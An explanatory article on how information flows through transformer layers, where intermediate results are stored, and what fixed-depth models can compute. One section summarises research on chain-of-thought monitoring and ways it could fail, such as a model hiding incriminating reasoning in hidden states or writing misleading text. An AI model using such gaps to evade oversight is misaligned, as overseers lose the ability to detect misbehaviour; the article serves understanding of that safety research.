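# Information flow in transformers and where they store intermediate results

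## How a transformer processes text

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all large language models today are transformers or close relatives of them. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. To write a reply, a program runs the model repeatedly and adds one piece each time.

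Many tasks take several steps, with the result of one step used in the next. To carry out such a task, a transformer has to store the early results until later steps use them. Where it can store them depends on the order in which the parts of the network run and on which parts receive output from which others.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The original transformer had two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. GPT-2 and most language models after it kept only the decoder, so they are called decoder-only. The basic structure has changed little since. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey last updated in April 2026, Raschka remarks on how similar GPT-2, from 2019, still is to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, although several parts have newer versions.

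### From text to vectors

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie". Given the text "My grandma makes the best apple", a good model should give "pie" a high probability.

The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Single letters would make the sequence very long (the full sentence has 36 characters), while a list of whole words would be enormous and still lack new words. Practical vocabularies hold common fragments such as "ing" and "pre", along with frequent whole words and single characters. Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. If each of the six words is one token, the text has six positions, and the model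 keeps a separate column of computation for each.

Next the model looks up each token in a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token from here on. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers (*Stream2LLM*, 2026). At this stage the vector for "apple" contains no information about "best" or "grandma".

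Most models also add information about word order. The original transformer added a position-dependent pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding. Most newer models instead rotate some of the vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on the position. A few, including Solar Open 2, use no position encoding.

### What one layer does

The six vectors now go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The layers all have the same structure, but each has its own weights. A layer consists of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update in two steps. In slightly simpler notation:

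$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$$

The subscript $i$ is the position, counted from the left, and the superscript $l$ is the layer, counted from the bottom. The hidden state $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $x_i^0$ is the embedding. The attention block of layer $l$, $\mathrm{Attn}^l$, takes as input the vectors that the layer below produced at position $i$ and at every position to its left. The vector halfway through the layer, $m_i^l$, is the only input to the feed-forward block, $\mathrm{FFN}^l$. The formula leaves out normalization, which modern models use to rescale the input of each block and keep training stable.

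The plus signs mean that each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After any layer, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum for later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of trained models do this, perhaps because many parts share a limited number of dimensions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares the arrangement to a computer program without loops, in which each line sets a new variable that all later lines can use.

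Attention takes a few more steps. At each position the block multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

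$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, and they suspected that very large dot products push softmax into a range where training can hardly adjust anything. The block then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, to get $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and another matrix maps this sum back to the full length of the residual stream.

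Suppose that at "makes" the scaled scores are 0 for "My", 2 for "grandma" and 1 for "makes" itself. Softmax converts these scores to weights of about 9%, 67% and 24%. Most of what the block adds at "makes" then comes from the value at "grandma", so the verb's column now holds some information about who does the making.

"The", "best" and "apple" get no weight in this example because they come later. The causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The output at a position therefore depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, so the model can use it to predict the next token.

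A layer runs several such attention operations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their outputs. Each head has its own query matrix, so one head can draw on the subject of a sentence while another draws on the previous word. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each group of four heads shares one set.

The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the first matrix expanded 512 numbers to 2,048, the function replaced negative numbers with zero, and the second matrix reduced the result to 512 numbers. The weights are the same at every position. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation in which the first matrix holds many pattern detectors and the second holds a vector to add when each detector's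 pattern is present. Many recent models split this block into "experts" and run only a few of them for each token. Solar Open 2, for example, uses 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters at a time.

Some of the newest models depart further from this description. Kimi K3, an open model from 2026, uses a form of linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, according to its model card. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of separate keys and values for every earlier token. Kimi K3 also changes the plain running sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the model's layers select from the input embedding, stored summaries of earlier groups of layers, and the running total of the current group.

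### From the top layer to the next token

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at position 6 by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. "Pie" might get 70%, "cake" 8%, and almost all other tokens close to 0%.

The program that runs the model then picks a token. It can take the most probable one or sample, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. Suppose it picks "pie". The program appends "pie" to the text at position 7, and the token's embedding passes through the layers like the six before it. The output at position 7 is a distribution over what follows "pie", probably with a full stop near the top. The program repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the text, or until the text reaches a length limit.

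### The grid of positions and layers

The computation can be pictured as a grid, with positions running from left to right in the order of the text and layers running from bottom to top. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) likewise describe a horizontal and a vertical axis in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. The bottom row, row 0, holds the embeddings, and the cell in column $i$ and row $l$ holds the hidden state $x_i^l$. For the six-word text in Llama-3.1-8B, the grid has six columns and 32 rows above the embeddings, so those rows hold 192 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

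The arrows in the grid follow from the layer formula. Each cell receives one arrow from the cell directly below it, which represents the residual stream running up the column. The other arrows represent attention and come from cells in the row below, in columns further left. For instance, the cell for "apple" in row 10 receives input from row 9 of all six columns, while the cell for "grandma" in row 10 receives input from row 9 of only "My" and "grandma". No arrow inside the grid points down or to the left. The next-token distributions sit above the top row, and the sampled token links the top of one column to the bottom of the next, outside the grid.

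One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass. It fills in every row for the columns that it covers.

### Reading a prompt and training: all positions at once

All the tokens in a user's prompt are available from the start, and each row of the grid depends only on the row below. The hardware can therefore compute a whole row at once, starting with row 1 for all six positions and continuing up to row 32. Engineers call this phase prefill. A prompt of 6,000 tokens goes through the same 32 layers as a prompt of six, but it takes far more arithmetic. In ordinary attention, the number of query–key comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. A serving program may split a very long prompt into chunks so that other users' requests don't have to wait, but it still processes many positions together.

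Training works in parallel for the same reason. The model learns from existing text, so the correct next token is already known at every position. Training takes every input from this text and none from the model's own predictions, a method called teacher forcing. In the example, the input at position 5 is "best" and the correct next token is "apple". Even if the model gives "chocolate" a higher probability, the input at position 6 is still "apple".

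Since all the inputs are available in advance, one forward pass yields a prediction at every position. The training program computes a loss for each prediction, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. The program adds up these losses and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. It repeats this on a huge amount of text.

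The recurrent networks that came before transformers computed the hidden state at each position from the hidden state at the previous one, so they had to process text one token at a time, even when the whole text was available. Transformers removed this dependence, which was a large part of their appeal. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller transformer in 12 hours on eight graphics processors.

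### Generating: one position at a time

The model generates tokens one at a time, because column 7 has no input until the program picks a token from the distribution above column 6. Each further token needs its own forward pass, which fills in one new column. A ten-token reply therefore takes one pass over the prompt, which produces the first new token, and then nine single-column passes, which engineers call the decode phase.

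In each of those passes, the attention blocks in the new column need the keys and values of all the earlier positions, at every layer. Under the causal mask, a new token changes nothing in the columns to its left, so the program stores these keys and values instead of recomputing them. This store is called the KV cache. It holds one set of keys and values for each earlier position at each layer, and every new token adds one more set per layer. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations. Old queries aren't stored, because each query is used only at its own position. Without the cache, the model would make the same predictions but need much more computation.

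Storing keys and values saves arithmetic but takes up memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size per token as $2 \times L \times H \times D \times b$ bytes, for $L$ layers, $H$ sets of keys and values per layer, vectors of length $D$ and $b$ bytes per number. The 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2$ bytes, or 128 KiB per token. A prompt of 4,096 tokens takes up 512 MiB, as Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) calculate in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 128,000 tokens, Li and colleagues calculate roughly 40 GiB. Each decode step produces one token and must fetch all the stored keys and values from memory, along with the model's weights, and memory speed usually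 limits generation more than arithmetic speed does.

Two requests that begin with the same tokens have identical cache entries for those tokens, so a server can compute the entries once and use them for both. *Tutti* (2026) puts the saving at up to about 90% of the cost per token.

A model can also generate text for its own later use, as in chain of thought (CoT), which is reasoning written out as tokens before the answer. Each token becomes an input and gets a column in the grid, so the positions that produce the answer can use it through attention, just as they use the prompt.

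## Which earlier results a layer can read

Each attention block reads only the hidden states from the layer directly below it, which include what the residual stream has carried up from lower layers. A hidden state at layer $l$ can therefore use hidden states at earlier positions only from layers below $l$.

Wang and colleagues write the set of earlier states within reach of position $i$ at layer $l$ as

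$$\mathcal{R}(i, l) = \{(j, k) : j < i,\ k < l\}$$

where $j$ is a position and $k$ a layer. The set leaves out the position's own column, which adds the states $(i, k)$ with $k < l$. Take "apple" at position 6 in the 32-layer model. At layer 10 it can draw on 5 × 10 = 50 states in the five earlier columns, counting the embeddings as row 0, and on ten more in its own column. At layer 1 it can draw on six embeddings and nothing else. The same holds at position 5,000 of a long text. The first layer there works from plain embeddings, even when the model has already taken the 4,999 earlier tokens through all 32 layers.

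No later position can read the top row. Layer 32 computes its keys and values from row 31, and there is no layer 33 to compute them from row 32. The program turns the top hidden state into next-token scores and then discards it, so the top layer's output never enters the KV cache, as Wang and colleagues point out.

In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) observed that a transformer doesn't use its most fully processed past states, although it has already computed them. They also described a second problem with the same cause. Each updated version of a result ends up at least one layer above the old one, so a model with a fixed number of layers can make only a limited number of updates.

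### Six updates in a four-layer model

Consider a prompt that gives a starting value and then six updates, each of which needs the result of the one before. Suppose that the model has four layers, that it works out each update at the last token of the statement, and that one layer is enough for one update. (If a real model needs two layers per update, it gets half as far.)

| Statement | Value | Layer that produces it |
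|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 3 | none, the text gives it |
| b = a + 2 | 5 | 1 |
| c = b − 1 | 4 | 2 |
| d = c + 4 | 8 | 3 |
| e = d − 2 | 6 | 4 |
| f = e + 3 | 9 | would need a layer 5 |
| g = f − 7 | 2 | would need a layer 6 |

Layer 1 can compute b, because the 3 and the 2 are both in the embeddings. Layer 2 has to compute c at the next statement, because b is in row 1 and layer 1 reads only row 0. The value of d then appears in row 3, where only layer 4 can read it at later positions. A later column can compute d again, but it has to follow the same chain and also reaches d at layer 3. Layer 4 produces e in the top row, where no later position can read it, so the model never computes f.

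A longer prompt doesn't change this, because extra text between or after the statements adds columns to the grid, each with the same four layers.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ for any task in which a state $s$ changes with each new input $x$. A transformer that follows the changes one at a time has to store each $s_t$ in a higher layer than $s_{t-1}$, so the number of layers limits how many changes it can follow in this way.

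In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a question about footwear as if Fred were at a river bank. When it was then asked whether he would find an ATM at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues explain the error with an experiment by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model. In that model's lower layers, the vector for "bank" mixed both meanings, and the river meaning became dominant only in deeper layers. In Mozer and colleagues' drawing, the sixth layer settles the meaning, so layers 1 to 5 process all the later tokens without it. By the layer formula, layer 6 does too. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often, so the example shows how the restriction can cause an error but is poor evidence of how often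 current models make one.

### Shortcuts that need fewer layers

A model that follows updates one by one needs one layer per update, but it may have a quicker method. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) draws this distinction for counting. A running counter that passes its total from each token to the next needs at least one layer per step, but a model can also gather the items from all positions in parallel, which removes the need for those sequential steps.

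The variable chain has a shortcut too. Every update in it adds or subtracts a known number, so g is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 − 2 + 3 − 7 = 2. An attention block can in principle collect all seven numbers at once, without computing d or e. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that, for some other kinds of update, the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of updates.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found both methods in trained models. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of one to five steps, much like the one above but with arithmetic modulo 23, so that every number fits in one token. The model had to give the answer immediately. When the training problems always listed the statements in the order of calculation, the model solved all the test problems of up to five steps. It also solved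 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had not been trained on either length.

To find out how the model did this, Lin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a problem, swapped in some hidden states from a run on a slightly different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. The hidden states that mattered were at the end of each statement, in a higher layer with each further step, forming the diagonal staircase from the table. In another test, they limited how far back each position could read. The model lost its ability completely when each position could read only the six tokens of its own statement, and recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous statement.

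After retraining on data with shuffled statements, the model solved only about 40% of five-step problems. With the statements in forward order, it still solved 92% when no variable followed a minus sign, but 20% when one did, as in "b = 3 − a". Lin and colleagues conclude that this model had learned to chain the numbers directly, which works as long as each number keeps its own sign. A statement like "b = 3 − a" flips the sign of everything before it. These problems can also be solved in parallel, since each number's final sign depends only on how many flips come after it, but the model apparently didn't learn that method. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, fell from nearly 100% to about 30% on three-step problems as more variables followed a minus sign.

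Fan and colleagues used a task that is harder to solve with shortcuts. Their small models read 100 random program statements that set, raised, lowered and printed variables. Some statements were conditional, such as "if x is 4, add 1 to y", so adding up the changes to y required first computing x. With three variables, a standard transformer reached 33.7% accuracy with four layers and 47.4% with eight. Their own design, the Feedback Transformer, lets every layer read a mixture of all the layers' hidden states at earlier positions, and it reached 99.1%. This gap fits the diagnosis well. With five variables, the standard transformer did worse with eight layers than with four (29.1% against 37.5%), which suggests that extra layers help only if the model learns to use them.

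### Why designers accept the restriction

A designer could add an arrow to the grid from the top of each column to the bottom of the next, but this would slow training. Without the arrow, a program training a 32-layer model on a 4,096-token text computes 32 rows one after another, each for all positions at once. With it, each column would have to wait for the previous one to finish, so the program would have to run 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 layer steps in sequence. The amount of arithmetic would hardly change, but most of the hardware would be idle.

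The longest chain of computation also determines the longest wait. Tang and Lu (2026) calculate in *Turbo Connection* that a link from one token's highest layer to the next token's lowest layer lengthens the longest path from $L$ layer steps to $kL$, for $L$ layers and $k$ tokens. They think training on all positions at once probably requires a fixed depth for every token. Mozer and colleagues similarly conclude that a model that can track any kind of state indefinitely has to give up some of the parallelism across the text during training.

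Fan and colleagues measured how much their design slows training. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the standard transformer trained at 296,000 words per second and finished in 1.2 days. The Feedback Transformer trained at 84,400 words per second and took 3.5 days, even after they had sped it up by using the same keys and values for all layers. A threefold slowdown was bearable for small models in 2020, but it is much harder to justify for a model whose training already takes months.

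Reading a prompt would slow down for the same reason, since prefill also depends on computing whole rows at once.

During generation, by contrast, all 32 rows of column 6 are finished when column 7 starts, so layer 1 of column 7 could read any of them without delay. Wang and colleagues write that restricting which rows a layer can read has no benefit at this stage. The model still can't use the finished rows this way, because it has no weights trained to do so. Several recent designs add a link from the finished rows to the next column's lower layers, known as latent feedback, and try to keep most of the training parallel.

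### The sampled token as the way down

In a standard transformer, one path does lead from the top of a column to the bottom of the next, by way of the sampled token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, set out the two routes between positions side by side:

$$\text{attention:}\quad x_i^{l} \to x_j^{l+1} \quad (i \le j)$$

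$$\text{token feedback:}\quad x_i^{L} \to p_i \to \text{token}_{i+1} \to x_{i+1}^{0}$$

Here $p_i$ is the next-token distribution above position $i$, and $L$ is the top layer. Attention carries information one layer up. Token feedback carries information from the top row to row 0, so whatever the token expresses passes through all the layers again.

This lets the four-layer model finish the calculation even though it is two layers short. At the end of the prompt, layer 4 can read d in row 3 and compute e, and the model can write "6". In the new column the 6 is in row 0, so layer 1 can add 3 to get f and layer 2 can subtract 7 to get g, with two layers left over.

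The model's own prediction becomes an input only when the model is generating text. In a prompt or a training text, the next token is already fixed.

The route also carries little information. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of $|V|$ entries, so it carries at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits, which is about 17 bits for 128,000 entries. It carries less when the earlier text makes one token nearly certain. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, roughly 3,900 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers and gets a factor of about 2,700.

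Such ratios overstate the difference, because the 65,536 bits are the space the vector takes up in memory. How much information it can convey depends on how many different vectors the rest of the model can distinguish. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) expresses a vector's capacity as $d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$ bits, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and $B$ is the number of values the model can distinguish in each. If 1,000 coordinates were effective, with four distinguishable values each, the vector's capacity would be 2,000 bits.

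Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text a model can recover from one vector. They left the weights of Llama-3.1-8B unchanged, put a single adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. Much of this success came from the model's own ability to predict English, so they also calculated how many bits of uncertainty the vector itself removed. It removed about 4,900 bits for passages from books and 4,500 for random words, or around 7% of the vector's raw size. At 17 bits per token, 4,900 bits is still enough to specify nearly 290 tokens. But they optimized each vector for a single text, and a model that computes its hidden states in a single pass may store far less information in each one.

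Ordinary hidden states also seem to have a limit on how much information they hold, well below what their raw size would allow. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the entropy, a measure of information content, of Llama 3.2-1B's hidden states on 262,144 texts. The estimates are approximate because they come from a second network trained to rebuild the states from yes-or-no features. At each layer, the estimate rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at a higher value in deeper layers.

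Discarding the top hidden state loses no information about the text, because the model computed that state from tokens that are all still in the context, and a later column could compute it again. But the completed computation is lost. Tirosh and colleagues write that when lower layers need a result that emerged deep in the stack, the model has to compute it again at an earlier layer or fail. A token's 17 bits are enough for many results, such as the digit 6. A half-formed plan or a weighing of several possible answers may take many tokens, each of which requires a forward pass.

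### When reasoning has to pass through text

An argument in AI safety relies on this restriction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper, proposes that developers read models' written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. It argues that this can work partly because chain of thought is the only route by which information can get from a transformer's later layers to its earlier ones, so long enough reasoning has to go through the text at some point.

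In a 32-layer model, a path that stays inside the grid has at most 32 layer steps, however many columns it crosses. If the model writes 100 tokens, a path through those tokens can go through all the layers again in each new column and reach about 3,200 steps. Korbak and colleagues therefore claim that, for a fixed number of tokens, the longest chains have to use the written reasoning.

The claim holds only for the standard architecture and for tasks with enough steps in sequence. Korbak and colleagues warn that newer designs, which do more of their reasoning in hidden states, might not need to write any of it out. Even in the standard architecture, the four-layer model gets as far as e without writing anything, and a model that finds a parallel shortcut gets further. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most harmful actions need reasoning that long. The term "chain of thought" also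 has to include any text the model generates, because the grid treats all generated text the same way. A draft answer or a note to itself can carry results from upper layers back to lower ones, just as a reasoning section can.

The restriction also doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could use words with entirely different meanings. They expect ordinary language by default, because models learn strong habits of human writing in their initial training, but they warn that heavy later training on results alone could erode those habits. Legible text can also be incomplete, because the model can leave incriminating steps in its hidden states and write out only harmless ones.

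Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument into a definition. They follow paths through the grid and stop whenever a path reaches something a person can interpret. In a standard transformer they count every token as interpretable, so an uninterrupted path can go up or to the right but never down. They suggest testing this assumption by checking whether someone who sees only the tokens can answer questions about the model's reasoning. If not, paths can also run down through the tokens, and the number of layers no longer limits how much the model can work out unobserved.

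## What a fixed number of layers can compute

In the chain of variables, a model could skip the intermediate values by adding all the numbers at once. Sums are unusually easy to shorten this way. Complexity theorists study which other tasks can be shortened by asking how deep a circuit has to be to solve them.

### Circuits and their depth

A circuit is a network of gates. Each gate takes in some bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes given enough hardware.

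A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with a separate circuit for each length $n$. They group problems into classes by how fast the circuits have to grow. In the classes below, circuit size is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

In the class NC¹, circuits have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length $n$. An output that depends on the whole input needs at least logarithmic depth with such gates, because each level can at most double the number of bits that a signal depends on. With 1,024 input bits, the circuit needs at least ten levels.

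The depth of a TC⁰ circuit doesn't depend on the length of its input. Its gates can have any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set value. These gates make counting easy. Parity, for example, is the task of deciding whether a string of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones. One level of threshold gates tests for "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on up to $n$, and a few more gates check whether the highest count reached is odd. The number of levels is the same for every $n$. Without threshold gates the class is AC⁰, and theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't solve Parity.

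P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if every step has to wait for the one before. The classes nest:

$$\mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

Most theorists expect each class to be strictly larger than the one before it.

### Why a transformer stays within TC⁰

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single forward pass. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved a first version of this result in 2022 for a simplified kind of attention, and later papers extended it to softmax attention. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) recounts these results.

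The proof turns the transformer into a circuit. An attention head has more numbers to add up as the text gets longer, but threshold circuits can do these sums and the division in softmax in constant depth. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so it doesn't depend on the length of the text. A longer text therefore makes the circuit wider, but each layer still becomes some fixed number $c$ of circuit levels, and 32 layers become $32c$ levels whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000.

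The theorem assumes that the number of layers doesn't grow with the text and that the model answers without writing any intermediate steps. The length of the vectors can grow at most polynomially with the length of the text. Each number in them has at most on the order of $\log n$ bits, because a single number with unlimited precision could encode an entire text. If the number of bits is constant, the limit is tighter, and the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024).

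The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so a transformer may still be unable to solve a problem in TC⁰. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that fixed-precision transformers can't recognize some of the patterns in TC⁰.

### Tracking a sequence of swaps

Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in a row. A text lists swaps, such as "swap places 1 and 2", and the model has to give the final order of the balls. Unlike the numbers in a sum, the swaps can give a different result if their order changes, so the model has to take that order into account. With three balls in the order ABC, for example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCA, while doing the same swaps in reverse gives CAB.

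The obvious method updates the row after each swap and uses one layer per update:

| Swap | Places | Row afterwards | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | A B C D E | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E | 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E | 2 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | A C B E D | 4 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | A C E B D | 5 |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | A D E B C | 6 |
| 7 | 1 and 2 | D A E B C | 7 |
| 8 | 4 and 5 | D A E C B | 8 |

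A faster method leaves the balls aside at first and merges neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement. Five digits are enough to write one down, each giving the old place of the ball that ends up there. Swaps 1 and 2 together give 23145: place 1 gets the ball from place 2, place 2 gets the ball from place 3, and place 3 gets the ball from place 1. The next layer merges neighbouring rearrangements in the same way, and the results form a tree:

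| Layer | At swap 2 | At swap 4 | At swap 6 | At swap 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23145 | 32154 | 15432 | 21354 |
| 2 | | 13254 | | 51423 |
| 3 | | | | 41532 |

The last entry, 41532, puts ball D first, then A, E, C and B. This is the same order the first method gave, but the tree needs three layers instead of eight. The tree also uses only connections that the grid's arrows allow. At each merge, the attention block at the later position reads the earlier rearrangement from the row below, and the feed-forward block combines it with the later one. Five balls have only 120 possible orders, so the feed-forward block has to handle 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs, however long the text is.

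Doubling the number of swaps adds one level to the tree, so a thousand swaps need 10 levels and a million need 20. If each model layer can compute one level, a 32-layer model could in principle track more than four billion swaps, while the step-by-step method could track only 32.

Any fixed number of layers still runs out eventually, and a cleverer method probably can't prevent this. Barrington proved in 1989 that composing rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC¹, a result that *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites in comparing circuits with transformers. "Complete" means that the task is in NC¹ and that every other problem in NC¹ can be translated into it with very little work. Any rearrangement of five objects consists of at most four swaps, so tracking swaps is just as hard. If threshold circuits of constant depth could do it for every length, they could solve everything in NC¹,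 and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. (With four balls or fewer, such circuits do exist.)

The tree works because two steps combined can be described as briefly as one. Many computations lack this property. The combined effect of two steps of a program with 100 bits of memory may depend on which of $2^{100}$ states the memory was in, and there may be no short way to describe that effect. Another example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from its wiring diagram and input bits. This problem is complete for P, so a logarithmic-depth method for it would yield one for every problem in P, and theorists doubt that such a method exists. On such tasks, a 32-layer model may run out of layers after a few dozen dependent steps.

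### What each remedy adds

Some changes to a transformer lengthen the longest path through the grid and so add serial depth. Others only add columns that work side by side, which is parallel width. For a 32-layer model, the difference looks like this:

| Change | Longest path, in layer steps | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | – |
| 100 filler tokens after the prompt | 32 | width |
| 100 written reasoning tokens | about 3,200 | depth, and one column per token |
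| 32 more layers | 64 | depth |
| Running the whole stack ten times | 320 | depth |

**Filler tokens.** A filler token, such as a dot, has no content for the task. Padding a text with many of them gives the model more positions to compute in. If padding lengthens a text from $n$ tokens to $n^2$, the TC⁰ theorem still applies, because the circuit has the same constant depth and its size is still polynomial in $n$. Polynomial padding therefore can't take a fixed-depth transformer out of TC⁰. It can help with problems inside TC⁰, since a transformer may otherwise lack room for a wide parallel computation. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that, with enough padding, fixed-depth transformers can solve every problem in the class. Padding doesn't help a model that has too few layers to finish the swap tree, because it adds no layers.

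**Written steps.** *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that a constant-depth transformer that writes $T$ tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. This holds even with constant precision and with vectors whose length grows only with $\log n$. The model can write one gate's output per token. For each gate, attention fetches the inputs from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block computes the output. With a polynomial number of tokens, the model can solve any problem in P. For the balls, the model can write the new row after every swap.

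Writing a few tokens doesn't change the class, though. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input length adds real power on sequential problems. *LED* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, reports the sharper result that a log-precision transformer stays within TC⁰ when it writes $O(\log n)$ steps for an input of length $n$. It stays there because so few texts are possible that a circuit can check all of them in parallel. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1, for example, can form only 1,024 texts. The circuit keeps the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point, and reads off its answer. With $\log_2 n$ binary tokens there are $n$ possible texts, so the circuit stays polynomial in size and constant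 in depth.

**Depth that grows with the input.** The swap tree needs about $\log_2 n$ layers, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that depth of this order lets transformers recognize all regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading. Tracking five balls is such a task, with 120 states. Transformers of this depth can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network. A standard parallel method finds all pairs of points that are one link apart, then all pairs up to two apart, then four, and so on, so it needs ten rounds for 1,000 points. If the usual conjectures about circuit classes are true, fixed-depth transformers can't do either task at every input length.

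**Looping.** A looped transformer adds depth by running the same block of layers several times. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write one loop as

$$h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r)$$

where $h_r$ stands for the hidden states after $r$ loops and $F_\theta$ for the block, whose weights $\theta$ are the same each time. A block of $L$ layers that runs $R$ times has a depth of $RL$. If $R$ grows with $\log n$, a model with a fixed set of weights can have the depth that the swap tree needs.

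Loops can also replace written steps. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues construct a looped model that reproduces $m$ steps of chain of thought in $m$ loops, if the model picks its tokens without randomness. Le and colleagues point out that this construction also uses $m$ extra positions, wider hidden states and more attention heads, so the result doesn't show what depth alone can do.

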